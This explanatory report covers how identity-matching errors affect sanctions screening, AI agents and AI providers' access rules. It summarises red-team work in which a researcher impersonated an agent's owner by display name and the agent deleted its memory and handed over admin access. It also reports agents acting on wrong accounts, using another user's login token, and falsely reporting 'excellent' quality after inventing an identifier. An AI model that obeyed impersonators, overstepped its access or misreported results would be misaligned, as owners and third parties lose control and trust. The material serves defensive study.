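# Entity resolution errors in AI identity and authorisation checks

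## What an identity check decides, and why missed matches go unseen

Entity resolution means deciding which records, names or accounts refer to the same real person or organisation. Statisticians usually call it record linkage, and computer scientists often call it entity matching. Hospitals use it to join up a patient's files, and statistical offices use it to combine registers. Banks use it to check whether a new customer appears on a sanctions list, a government's list of people and companies whose money they may not handle. AI systems now depend on it too. An AI agent, a model that takes actions such as sending e-mail or making payments for someone, needs to establish who is instructing it, whom it is dealing with, and whether a rule protects anyone its action affects.

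An entity is the real person or organisation. A record is a set of data about an entity, such as a row in a customer file or an entry on a list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Glossary* of digital identity terms, defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to a single entity within a given context and never to another in that context. If every record of a person carried the same identifier, entity resolution would be a lookup. Usually, the records share no identifier. *FlexRL* (Robach, van de Wiel and Hof, 2026), which presents a software package for linking data, describes the fields usually available instead, such as birth year, sex and postal code. None of these identifies a person by itself, and any of them may be missing, mistyped or out of date.

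Under NIST's definition, two entities cannot share an identifier, but one entity can have many. Somebody with five accounts has five valid identifiers, and nothing in those identifiers shows that they belong to the same person.

### Three questions in one check

An identity check usually combines three questions, and a system can fail even if it answers two of them correctly.

Authentication checks whether a party holds the credential for an account. In NIST's wording, the claimant proves "possession and control" of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Entity resolution determines which real party the account holder is. Authorisation determines whether that party may do what it is trying to do. NIST defines authorisation as a decision to grant access, which software typically makes based on the party's attributes.

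A valid credential shows only that a claimant is connected to an account, so it doesn't settle the question of entity resolution. Identity proofing, in which a service inspects documents such as passports before opening an account, settles only part of it. NIST uses the term "identity resolution" more narrowly, to mean collecting enough information to distinguish one applicant from everyone else in the population the service covers. A service can do that perfectly and still not know that the applicant appears on another organisation's list under a different spelling.

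*Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), describes a British case. OFSI enforces financial sanctions for the UK Treasury. On 6 February 2023 a British citizen, whom the UK had sanctioned in December 2020, used a UK passport to open an account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland. The passport and the sanctions list spelled the name slightly differently, and the bank's automatic sanctions screening raised no alert. By 24 February the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39, and OFSI later fined it £160,000. The bank had failed to connect the name in the passport with the name on the list. OFSI had no complaint about the passport itself, and nobody disputed what the law required once the bank knew its customer.

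Work on AI agents has begun to separate the questions, but only partly. In a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put identification, authentication and authorisation under separate headings and invite comments on each. By identification they mainly mean labelling agents, so that an access system can tell an agent from a human and link the agent to a specific user. They also ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human one, and they leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of the project. A company that built all of this well would know which user account an agent acts for, but it would still need entity resolution to tell whether the account holder is someone it barred last year under a different e-mail address.

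### Principals, counterparties and protected parties

An AI system may need to recognise a party in any of three roles. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the system is authorised to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, uses the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names them as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users.

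A counterparty is the person or organisation on the other side of a transaction or service, such as a buyer, a payee or a customer who wants an account. A protected party is someone a rule tells the system to shield from some action, for example a patient whose file an agent must not send out, or a former customer who has asked for no further contact. Askell and colleagues similarly distinguish principals from those whose interests Claude should weigh, such as third parties in a conversation. "Protected party" is a narrower category than "third party" because a particular rule has to name or describe each protected party. This creates the matching problem, since the system can apply the rule only if it recognises the party when they appear.

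A party's role depends on the interaction. The same firm can instruct an agent on Monday and receive a payment from another client's agent on Tuesday, and a user who gives instructions may also be someone a rule protects.

### The two errors and how to count them

Whether two records belong to the same entity is a separate question from whether a system declares that they do. The literature uses "matched" for both. *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, a Statistics Canada article, points out that the field's founding paper (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) used the word for records that truly belong together, while computer scientists use it for records that software has paired. Here, "true match" has the first meaning and "declared match" the second.

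A missed match, or false negative (FN), is a true match that the system fails to declare. A false match, or false positive (FP), is a declared match between records of different parties. With TP for the true matches that the system does declare, the standard measures are these, in the form that *A Comprehensive Bayesian Approach to Entity Resolution for Data with Multiple Truths* (2026) and most other work shares:

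- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true matches that the system finds.
- False-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share that it misses, which equals one minus recall.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of declared matches that are true. One minus precision is the false discovery rate.

An operator can calculate precision by inspecting only the matches the system declared. Recall and the false-negative rate have false negatives (FN) in their denominators, which are the true matches the system missed.

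A simulation by Robach and colleagues shows that a package can declare few false matches and still miss most of the true ones. They generated two files of 250 and 300 records with 200 people in common, added a few errors and missing values, let one field change over time, and ran several linkage packages at their default settings. On average, the package diyar declared about 38 matches, of which 35 were true and 3 were false. Another package, fedmatch, found 122 true matches but also declared 126 false ones. An auditor who saw only the declared matches would have rated diyar the most accurate package in the comparison, because the roughly 165 true matches it missed would not have been among them.

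Raising a matcher's threshold, the score above which a pair counts as a match, removes false matches but misses more true ones. Robach and colleagues state that nobody can therefore reduce both errors at once, which holds for a single matcher but less well when comparing different matchers. In the same simulation, their own model found as many true matches as a rival package (114) with fewer false matches (26 against 68), although they acknowledge that the simulated data suited their model. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) built a system at Walmart and concluded in *Entity Resolution in Practice* that the two errors need separate repairs. They used hard rules that veto bad pairs to improve precision, and a more varied search for candidate pairs to improve recall.

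High rates can also mislead. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) simulates Germany's plan to replace its 2031 census with linked registers. Precision was very high and recall moderately high, but with error-prone data and only the core identifiers, the linkage missed 731,874 true matches even in the best-case scenario for the registers. That count matters to a census office because someone must resolve the missing links. A bank or an AI provider would miss far fewer matches, perhaps a handful, but a single missed match may involve the one party for whom the list exists.

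### Which error is dangerous depends on the list

Most rules about parties amount to a list. An allow list names parties that may do something, a deny list names parties that may not, and a protection list names parties the system must shield. The same two errors have very different consequences for each type of list.

When a system misses a match on a deny list, the action goes through as it would for any other customer, and the listed party has no reason to report the error. A false match is easier to notice because it stops an innocent customer, who will complain, or at least the case reaches a reviewer who can see that the birth dates differ. Missed matches on a protection list are also hard to notice. If an agent fails to recognise a patient whose file it must not send, it sends the file, and the patient is usually not in the conversation to object. The user who wanted the file notices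 at once when the agent wrongly treats an ordinary file as protected.

On an allow list, the dangerous error is the false match rather than the missed match. A false match gives a stranger someone else's permissions, and the stranger has no more reason to report it than the sanctioned customer had. A missed match locks out a rightful party, who can report the problem. For example, an employee whose new surname does not match the personnel file cannot instruct the company's agent, and says so. An agent's check on its principals works as an allow list, so it needs the opposite kind of caution from its check on protected parties, even if the same matching software runs both.

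Pavani and colleagues describe how false matches can spread unseen. If a system treats A and C as a match because both match B, a single false match can chain hundreds of unrelated records together. On an allow list, every record in the chain could then inherit the permissions of the others. A false match can also let someone through a deny-list check. If an operator keeps a file of customers it has already investigated and cleared, that file is in effect an allow list, and someone on the deny list whom the system falsely matches to a cleared customer passes without an alert.

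A missed match on an allow list can also go unseen, because the person refused may not complain. To complain, they must notice the refusal, understand that it was a mistake and have somewhere to report it, and some people will give up.

### Fifty listed parties among a million customers

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 customers, 50 of whom are on a deny list. Its check has a false-negative rate of 20% and raises 2,000 alerts. Suppose the staff who review the alerts judge every one correctly.

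| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 found | 1,960 false matches | 2,000 |
| No alert | 10 missed matches | 997,990 correctly passed | 998,000 |
| Total | 50 | 999,950 | 1,000,000 |

Ten listed parties pass the check undetected. Reviewers see 2,000 alerts, confirm 40 and dismiss 1,960, so precision is 2%. The reviewers and their employer both know that 98% of the alerts are false matches. These are the only errors the operator can see, because the ten missed parties are among the 998,000 customers who triggered no alert.

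The operator would see 40 confirmed alerts out of 2,000 whether 40 customers were on the list and the check found them all, or 400 were on the list and the check missed 360. The false-negative rate is zero in the first case and 90% in the second, so the alerts alone cannot show how many matches the check missed.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal missed matches. The check classifies 99.8% of customers correctly, but a check that never raised an alert would classify 99.995% correctly. Spot checks do little better, because a random sample of 1,000 customers from the bottom row has about a 1% chance of containing any of the ten missed matches.

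The visible figures can also lead the operator to make the check worse. Suppose the company raises its threshold, and the alerts fall from 2,000 to 1,000, of which 30 are true. This halves the workload and raises precision from 2% to 3%, but it also doubles the number of listed parties who pass, from ten to twenty. No report based on the alerts will show that increase.

Statisticians face the same asymmetry. In *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) call missed links "particularly difficult to detect", because typing errors, missing data and changes of address make two records of one person look different. They consider the false discovery rate more feasible to estimate. Missed matches can also be estimated, but only with evidence from outside the alerts.

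In practice such evidence often turns up by luck. At Halifax a separate screen, for people with prominent public roles, raised an alert the day after the account opened because its commercial list happened to include the passport spelling. A reviewer took up the case on 20 February and found that the customer had been under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that the UK had since lifted them. Another £75,000 reached the account before an internal investigation of a related account exposed the customer on 24 February. The earlier assumption that reviewers judge every alert correctly was therefore too optimistic.

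Apple took longer to find its missed match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), a release from the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, Apple screened its app developers on the same day in February 2015 that the office listed a Slovenian software firm. Apple's records had the firm as "SIS DOO" and the list had "SIS d.o.o.". The screening tool did not connect the two names, so it raised no alert, although the address in Apple's records matched the published one. Apple identified the firm in February 2017, after it had improved the tool.

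Both companies reported themselves after finding the problem, which is how the details became public. A missed match that nobody finds leads to no disclosure or penalty notice, so enforcement cases show how misses happen but not how common they are.

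## How an AI agent recognises its principal and the people it must protect

Halifax and Apple each began with a customer's record and compared it with a list. An AI agent often begins with only a phrase or a name. A user writes "send this to my accountant", or a message arrives from someone called Chris, and the agent has to work out which particular account, contact or record is meant before it can apply any rule.

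### Identifiers and descriptions

An AI agent can identify its principal and the people it must protect in four main ways. It can use the session, which is the connection a message arrives through and may belong to a logged-in account. It can read a stored profile, such as a settings file that records who the owner is. It can search a directory, such as a contact list or customer database. Or it can rely on conversational cues, such as how a person writes and what they seem to know.

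Each route gives the agent a key, the piece of data it uses to decide that a sender or record is the party in question. A key that is not an identifier in NIST's sense is only a description, which can fit several people or stop fitting the person it used to fit.

| Key | Kind | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User ID that a platform assigns to an account | Identifier | Means nothing on another platform |
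| E-mail address | Identifier | A provider or employer may reassign it |
| Display name, such as "Chris" | Description | The account holder can change it |
| Name and postcode | Description | Two people can share both |
| "My accountant" | Description | Depends on a profile that may be out of date |
| Tone or apparent knowledge | Description | Other people can imitate it |

An agent resolves "my accountant" in two steps. It looks up the accountant's name in a stored profile, then looks up that name in a directory to get an address. Only the address is an identifier, and it is the right one only if both lookups were correct.

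When somebody has properly logged in, the session is the safest way to identify them, because the software can carry the account number without relying on the model. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents on a utility's billing line, works this way. The agent asks for an account number, a full name and one further detail, such as the amount of the last bill. Once a verification tool has confirmed these details, every later tool uses the verified account, whatever identifier the model supplies. But some sessions involve no login. The documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal AI agents, warns that its session key selects a conversation's context and does not authenticate the user.

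OpenClaw identifies an agent's owner by a platform name and an account number on that platform. This is a well-chosen key because it includes the platform within which the account number is unique. An operator can also use a setting to declare that accounts on several channels belong to one person, which is entity resolution done by hand. If the operator leaves out an account, OpenClaw treats messages from that account as a stranger's.

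Software can still use a bad key to identify people. OSV's *Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names*, an entry in a public software flaw database, describes versions of OpenClaw whose allow list for the chat service Slack could match on display names. The entry rates the flaw as high severity (8.6 out of 10) because an account holder could change their display name to match somebody else's entry on the list.

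### The false owner in *Agents of Chaos*

In February 2026 a language model made the same mistake without any such flaw in the software. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several OpenClaw agents e-mail accounts, control of their own machines and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, defined as the person who configures it and can change or revoke its permissions. The eighth case study concerns an agent called Ash and its owner, Chris.

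A researcher took the display name of Chris, the owner of an AI agent called Ash, and asked Ash for privileged actions. In the channel where Ash had already dealt with the researcher, it checked the Discord user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had none of that history, so it relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation and accepted the researcher as Chris. Ash then deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of interactions with people. The researcher was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access to it.

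The account was the same in both channels, so the failure came from the choice of key. Ash used an identifier in one place and a description in the other. The result was a false match on an allow list, which gave away considerable permissions. In another case study, Ash spent over an hour promising, under pressure from a researcher, to leave the server, then reversed the decision after a single message from the real Chris.

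This case study shows that an agent can check the right key in one conversation and fail to check it in the next. It doesn't show how often that happens, because it covers a single failure by one agent, running on the model Kimi K2.5, observed by people who were looking for failures.

Shapira and colleagues propose writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's system instructions, next to the name, so that the agent can make the same comparison in every channel. They call this a partial remedy. A Discord ID does not help when a message claiming to be from Chris arrives by e-mail, and some environments have no stable identifier. They conclude that any agent remains exposed if it relies on the identity a sender presents, without cryptographic proof or several independent checks.

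As described, the set-up also let the agents edit every file in their workspace, including their operating instructions. An owner's ID stored in one of these files gives no protection if a stranger can persuade the agent to change it, so the ID must be stored where the agent cannot edit it. Extra verification before risky actions, such as deleting memory, would add a second safeguard.

### Choosing between two valid records

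An agent can also pick the wrong person when nobody is deceiving it. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks they had written. Most tasks had several plausible targets, such as two people called Alex or several old launch plans. In the four set-ups that required the agent to act, it never chose the wrong tool but acted on the wrong target in 24% to 26% of runs.

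That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The agents chose wrongly in 20% of runs when people or objects shared a name, and in 90% to 100% when the right calendar event depended on its date or purpose. They made no errors when choosing between similar customer accounts. Suresh Babu and Indukuri therefore present the figures as a diagnosis and make no claim about how common such errors are in real offices.

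The study also tested a gate between choosing an action and carrying it out. Each candidate target gets a score for how well it fits the user's words. The agent may act only if the best candidate scores above a minimum and leads the runner-up by a set margin. Otherwise it asks or stops. The experiment used prompts telling the model to compare the candidates in place of a calibrated score. The gate eliminated all wrong-target actions, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 32%, and to 26% in a stricter version that also required recorded evidence for each choice.

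Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked an unnecessary question, but they counted only questions on tasks with a single plausible target. Agents that acted directly hit the right target in 74% of runs, so the gate must have held back about 42 runs in every hundred that would have been correct. The comparison also puts the ungated agents at a disadvantage, because they were not allowed to ask. An ordinary agent that could ask when in doubt would presumably fall somewhere between the two.

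An agent will ask who it is dealing with only if it notices that there is a doubt. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took a customer-service benchmark in which the agent finds a shopper by name and zip code, and added a second customer with the same details. The benchmark's search tool returns only the first match, with no sign that there may be others. When the added customer came first in the database, 13 agents changed the wrong customer's account in 23% of conversations, mostly without questioning whose it was. The rate was 26% when the simulated caller could also give a street address if asked.

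Newer models did little better. Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. Neither model changed the wrong account when the tool listed every match. In a simpler test, where the tool returned one record and reported a total of two, both models opened the second record every time and never acted on a guess. Most of the 36 older agents did worse on that test. They acted on the record in view in 54% of runs, and in 20% of runs when the tool listed both records.

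Zhao and colleagues prove that a better model cannot solve the hidden case. If everything the agent can read is the same whether one matching customer exists or two, it must be equally likely to act before asking its first question in both situations. If what it can read is only similar, its probabilities of doing so can differ by no more than the statistical distance between what it sees in each situation. Telling the agent to be more careful therefore makes it stop more often for everyone, including the large majority of customers who have no namesake.

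Asking the caller does not always prevent a wrong change either. The two newer models made 14 of their wrong changes after raising a doubt about the account. In 10 of those cases, the caller had replied with something that was true of both customers.

Zhao and colleagues created the collision deliberately, so the one-quarter rate does not estimate how often this happens in real use. They also examined 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly return just the first match for a key that several records can share, three of them in benchmarks. Among the tools in real toolkits that limit their results, about 40% do not indicate that more exist. Nearly all of them return at least ten results, so two namesakes would both appear, but a very common name in a large directory could still exceed the limit.

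Agents have improved a great deal in cases where the directory does show the candidates. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reran 690 simulated office tasks from 2024. Harmful side effects, such as an e-mail to the wrong person, had fallen from 26% of tasks with GPT-4 to 1.9% with Claude Fable 5. Errors in e-mail addresses had almost disappeared, because newer models look addresses up, while older ones made them up from a pattern. Both percentages cover every kind of harmful action, and Styles and Miller changed some tasks and scoring rules between the two tests. The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

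Other recent benchmarks suggest that the problem persists. In *OfficePrism* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the typical mistake in finding data is to pick the wrong one of two similarly named records or to search with a slightly wrong filter. *AutoBuddy* (2026), a simulated workplace, found wrong-target errors in 20.7% of executions in collaboration tasks, although these include incomplete audiences and wrong documents as well as wrong people. It also found the opposite fault in business systems, where agents stopped to ask in 28.9% of executions, often because they mistook two separate requests about the same account for conflicting ones.

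An agent that writes guidelines for itself can repeat a guess about who someone is. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a guideline that an agent wrote after it had entered attendees' names where the e-mail tool needed addresses. Under the guideline, if several contacts match a name, the agent picks the best one by exact name, same city or most recent contact, and asks if the choice is still ambiguous. This is reasonable for a lunch invitation, but recent contact with someone is poor evidence that they are the patient a medical letter is meant for.

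### Identifiers that match nothing

*When AI Acts on the Wrong Identity*, an essay by Hogkinson published by the software vendor Splunk, distinguishes invented identifiers from swapped ones. An invented identifier is often noticed because nothing exists under it, but when one valid identifier is swapped for another, the logs show a success. The essay offers no measurements, and a factory case suggests that invented identifiers are noticed less often than it implies.

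*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that had to report on defects at a bonding station. The agent made up a station number, got no rows back from the database, and reported that quality was excellent. The real station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. In a controlled experiment with unrestricted inputs, the model made up 43% of the identifier values in 72 tool calls.

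A search for a person can fail in the same way as that search for a machine. If an agent looks up a customer on a deny list or a protection list under an identifier that does not exist, it finds nothing, which is also the result for a customer with no restrictions. A lookup tool can prevent this confusion by returning an error for an unknown identifier and an empty result only for a known party with no entry. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), another workplace benchmark, records a related failure in which an agent made up a user ID for a named employee, so the task meant for her never reached her. In another run, the agent assigned a personnel case to the wrong person.

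Agents also overlook contradictions between the details they receive. In a retail test, *KC-Bench* (2026) gave agents a customer name and an e-mail address that did not belong together. The agents missed the conflict just as often when the two were plainly unrelated as when they looked alike. The paper recommends leaving such checks to fixed rules in the tools, as the billing-line design does.

Strict rules can shut out legitimate users when the input is unreliable, and speech is the clearest example. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes callers whose authentication fails because the agent mishears their names. Accents did more damage than any other audio condition in its tests, though the effect varied widely and one provider's system was almost unaffected. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, authentication succeeded in 60% of conversations with one system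 and 93% with another, though part of the gap came from conversations that ended early. When an agent mishears a legitimate caller and rejects them, the error is a missed match on an allow list.

### What signed credentials settle

A display name is weak evidence because anyone can type it. A signed credential depends on a secret that only its holder should have. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a scheme for agents with four layers. Two of them fingerprint the agent's model and its behaviour, so that a service can detect a swapped model. The other two, cryptographic identity and delegation, concern who stands behind the agent. Three terms help to explain them:

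- A decentralised identifier is one that its holder creates from a public key. Whoever has the matching private key can sign messages, and anyone can check the signature.
- A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder by somebody else, such as an auditor.
- A delegation record ties an agent's actions to a human who has authorised them, within set permissions, a budget and a period of time.

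A service can use a valid delegation record to confirm that the holder of a particular key authorised this agent, that nobody has altered the record since, and that the request is within the record's limits. An agent that required the owner's signature would have rejected the false Chris in any channel, as long as the real Chris had kept his private key secret.

The signature does not establish who holds the key. Ramil and colleagues say that people would still authenticate through existing systems, and that their scheme only binds those identifiers to the agent. If someone opened the underlying account under a variant spelling, as in the Halifax case, the delegation record would still verify but would have the same gap. Ramil and colleagues also assume an adversary who can register valid identifiers at almost no cost. A barred customer could therefore create a new key and return with valid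 signatures, while the deny list still contained only the old key.

A valid signature from an employee's key does not show that the employee may act for the company. Evidence of the key holder's identity and authority has to come from outside the credential, for example from identity documents, company registers or an AI provider's customer access rules.

An agent can also store a credential without recording whose it is. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested seven agents whose memory held an unlabelled but valid login token belonging to another user. Each agent used the token in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and the other user's account changed in 4 to 15 of them. No agent used the token in runs without the memory. The agents rarely checked whose account they had entered. One model queried the profile in 12 of 98 runs and another in 5 of 116. The service accepts the token because it is valid.

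An owner label may not be enough, either. In one run, an agent ignored the label and bought one user's earbuds with the other user's saved card. The agent passed all nine of the benchmark's tests because the user who had asked for earbuds got them.

### Recognising people who are not in the conversation

A protected party is often absent, so the agent has only a description to identify them by, such as a name in a request or an address in a file. By contrast, a principal can log in, and a counterparty can produce a document.

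The second customer in the retail experiment was in this position. The agents should not have disclosed her details to a stranger, but when the search tool returned her record first, they showed the caller something from it in about 92% of conversations. Zhao and colleagues compared four designs for the tool, with a caller who knew their own street address. The figures for the first three designs are averaged over both orders of the two records, because a real database could hold either customer first.

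| What the lookup returns | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data shown | Other customer's street named | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, street partly masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| No match until the caller gives the right street | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Listing every match helped the caller more than it helped the other customer, because agents read both profiles to tell them apart and then repeated what they had read. With house numbers masked, agents still leaked the other customer's street by reading out both streets and asking the caller to choose. The street check compares the address on the server and gives the agent nothing about either customer until one matches. For a truthful caller, its zeros follow from that design, so the informative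 result is that agents completed as many tasks as they did with no second customer (66.0%). The check tells namesakes apart but does not authenticate the caller, because anyone who knows the street would pass.

Some people ask an agent for protection only after it has harmed them. In another case study by Shapira and colleagues, Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them objected and demanded that it delete everything it held about the researchers. Ash removed names, e-mail addresses and research descriptions from its memory files, but its current session still contained the conversation, and in a separate private exchange it acknowledged knowing the researcher. The researcher was deliberately pressuring the agent, but a sincere request would raise the same difficulty. An agent that has erased everything about a person cannot recognise the next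 mention of them, so it cannot withhold their name. To protect the person, it has to retain some key for recognising them, preferably in a store that it uses only for this check.

The simplest such check is a name filter, which blocks any message containing a protected name. Suppose a clinic's agent must not disclose anything about a patient called Anna Berg, and 100 draft messages would disclose something about her. Sixty contain her full name, 25 say "Mrs Berg" and add details, and 15 give only her patient number. The filter stops 60, a false-negative rate of 40%. It also blocks messages about a supplier also called Anna Berg, and the staff complain. The clinic therefore changes the filter to block a message only if it contains both her name and her date of birth, which is true of 20 of the 100 messages. This ends the complaints but doubles the false-negative rate to 80%.

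Attaching the protection to the patient's record avoids part of this problem. Any tool that reads the record can then block its release, whatever name the request uses. This protects data the agent fetches from the record, but not what a user pastes into the conversation or what the agent has already stored in its notes.

An agent can also match a protected party to the right record and still fail them because the record is out of date. If the clinic's file lists an address the patient left last year, a letter meant for the patient goes to whoever lives there now. Better matching would not prevent this. Somebody has to keep the record current or confirm the address before the letter goes out.

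## How AI and computing providers identify the customer behind an account

The companies that supply AI models and computing power also have to recognise people they never meet. Their access rules increasingly depend on who controls a customer, but they can observe an account, a payment method and the network address of its requests. To apply such a rule, a provider has to connect the account to a person or company, and then that company to its owners.

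### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms ban the use of Claude in certain countries, including China and Russia. Chinese companies continued to use it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to organisations controlled from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. The ban now covers any organisation in which companies with headquarters in such a region hold a direct or indirect stake of more than 50%. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

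Anthropic argues that the law in countries such as China can compel these companies, wherever they operate, to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also objects that the companies could use Claude to develop competing models, so the rule serves Anthropic's commercial interests as well as the security aims it cites.

The change made the check much harder, because a network address is some evidence of where a customer is but not of who owns it. Suppose a software firm in Singapore belongs to a holding company in Luxembourg, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen. The firm's registration, bank card and office network would all correctly place it in Singapore. Anthropic would have to trace the ownership two steps up to find the company its rule bars, and if each owner held only part of the shares, it would also have to calculate the Shenzhen company's indirect stake. The 2025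 announcement gives the percentage but no method for checking it.

According to *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, Anthropic's rules as of November 2026 exclude people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. They also exclude employees of companies registered in an unsupported region, even if the employees work in a supported country. To identify those employees, Anthropic would need to know who employs them, and someone who pays for a personal subscription may never have told it.

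### One actor behind thousands of accounts

A provider can check who owns a customer only once it knows which company the customer is. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hide their identities. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to them: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Their alleged purpose was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly distil their own models, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

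Each account averaged about 690 exchanges, which would not be remarkable for a programmer who uses Claude every day. A single request could also look harmless. Anthropic's sample prompt, for example, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-grounded insights. The pattern became visible only when variations of a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

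One of the two kinds of matching Anthropic had to do was connecting the accounts to each other. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent traffic in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours, which would be unlikely if the customers were unrelated.

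Anthropic also had to identify who was behind the accounts. It relied on network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. The metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the third campaign matched MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

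Some of these signals may identify only a reseller, because the laboratories allegedly bought access through proxy services that resell Claude. Two accounts run by one reseller may share a payment method and a network address even if different customers use them. To link the accounts to a laboratory, Anthropic needed evidence about who was sending the requests, such as the staff profiles. Anthropic expresses high confidence in all three attributions, but the disclosure describes the evidence without reproducing the logs, so outsiders cannot test how well the evidence distinguished a laboratory from the reseller's other customers.

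One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Entity resolution normally assumes that each record belongs to one party. Here, one account could carry requests from several customers, and a customer's requests could be spread over many accounts. An investigator who merged all the accounts would correctly identify the reseller, but would still need to sort the requests to avoid attributing unrelated customers' traffic to a laboratory.

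Anthropic found 24,000 accounts but did not disclose a false-negative rate, so the laboratories could have used 25,000 or 100,000. It also did not disclose whether the 24,000 include the proxy network's 20,000 accounts. The count is also a poor measure of progress, because these networks replaced each banned account with a new one. A provider can find more accounts every month while the number in operation stays the same.

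### How enforcement changed during 2026

The ownership rule seems to have changed little during 2026. In November, Russian media reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies, but Meduza compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's page on supported regions and found them identical. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which prompted the reports, describes most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules.

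By February Anthropic had built tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts and had begun sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it identified as the most common routes for creating fraudulent accounts. In April it began asking some users for a government ID and a selfie, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

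Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, reportedly still had access to Claude in the summer (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises the Financial Times investigation behind the story. Ant reportedly gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reportedly reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's network address. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure. According to the investigation, these practices broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese law.

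Each route hides a different fact from the provider:

| Route | What the provider is likely to see | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign subsidiary | A company registered in a supported country | Who owns the company |
| Reimbursed personal subscription | An individual's payment details and a VPN's address | Where the person is and who employs them |
| Cloud platform | Traffic from the platform | Who the platform's customer is, and who owns it |
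| Proxy reseller | Accounts in other people's names | Who is sending the requests |

A better search of company registers would help with the subsidiary and perhaps with the cloud customer, but not with the reimbursed engineer, whose connection to ByteDance appears in an expense claim that Anthropic never sees. Anthropic also relies on another company's check when a customer gets access through a cloud provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of other companies' products, but many of these people have no account with Anthropic.

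Anthropic responded by looking for other signals, including the time zone on a user's computer, and by targeting services that relay requests through overseas accounts. A time zone is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can change the setting and a business traveller's laptop may switch to Shanghai time automatically. It is more useful when combined with other signals, for example when hundreds of accounts share both a payment method and a time zone.

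Free Press Journal also describes a letter to US senators in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of another distillation campaign. The alleged campaign involved thousands of fake accounts and tens of millions of interactions, making it larger than the three February campaigns combined. If the accusation is right, Anthropic's improved detection did not prevent an operation of that size, although it eventually found the campaign.

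### The US rule on remote computing

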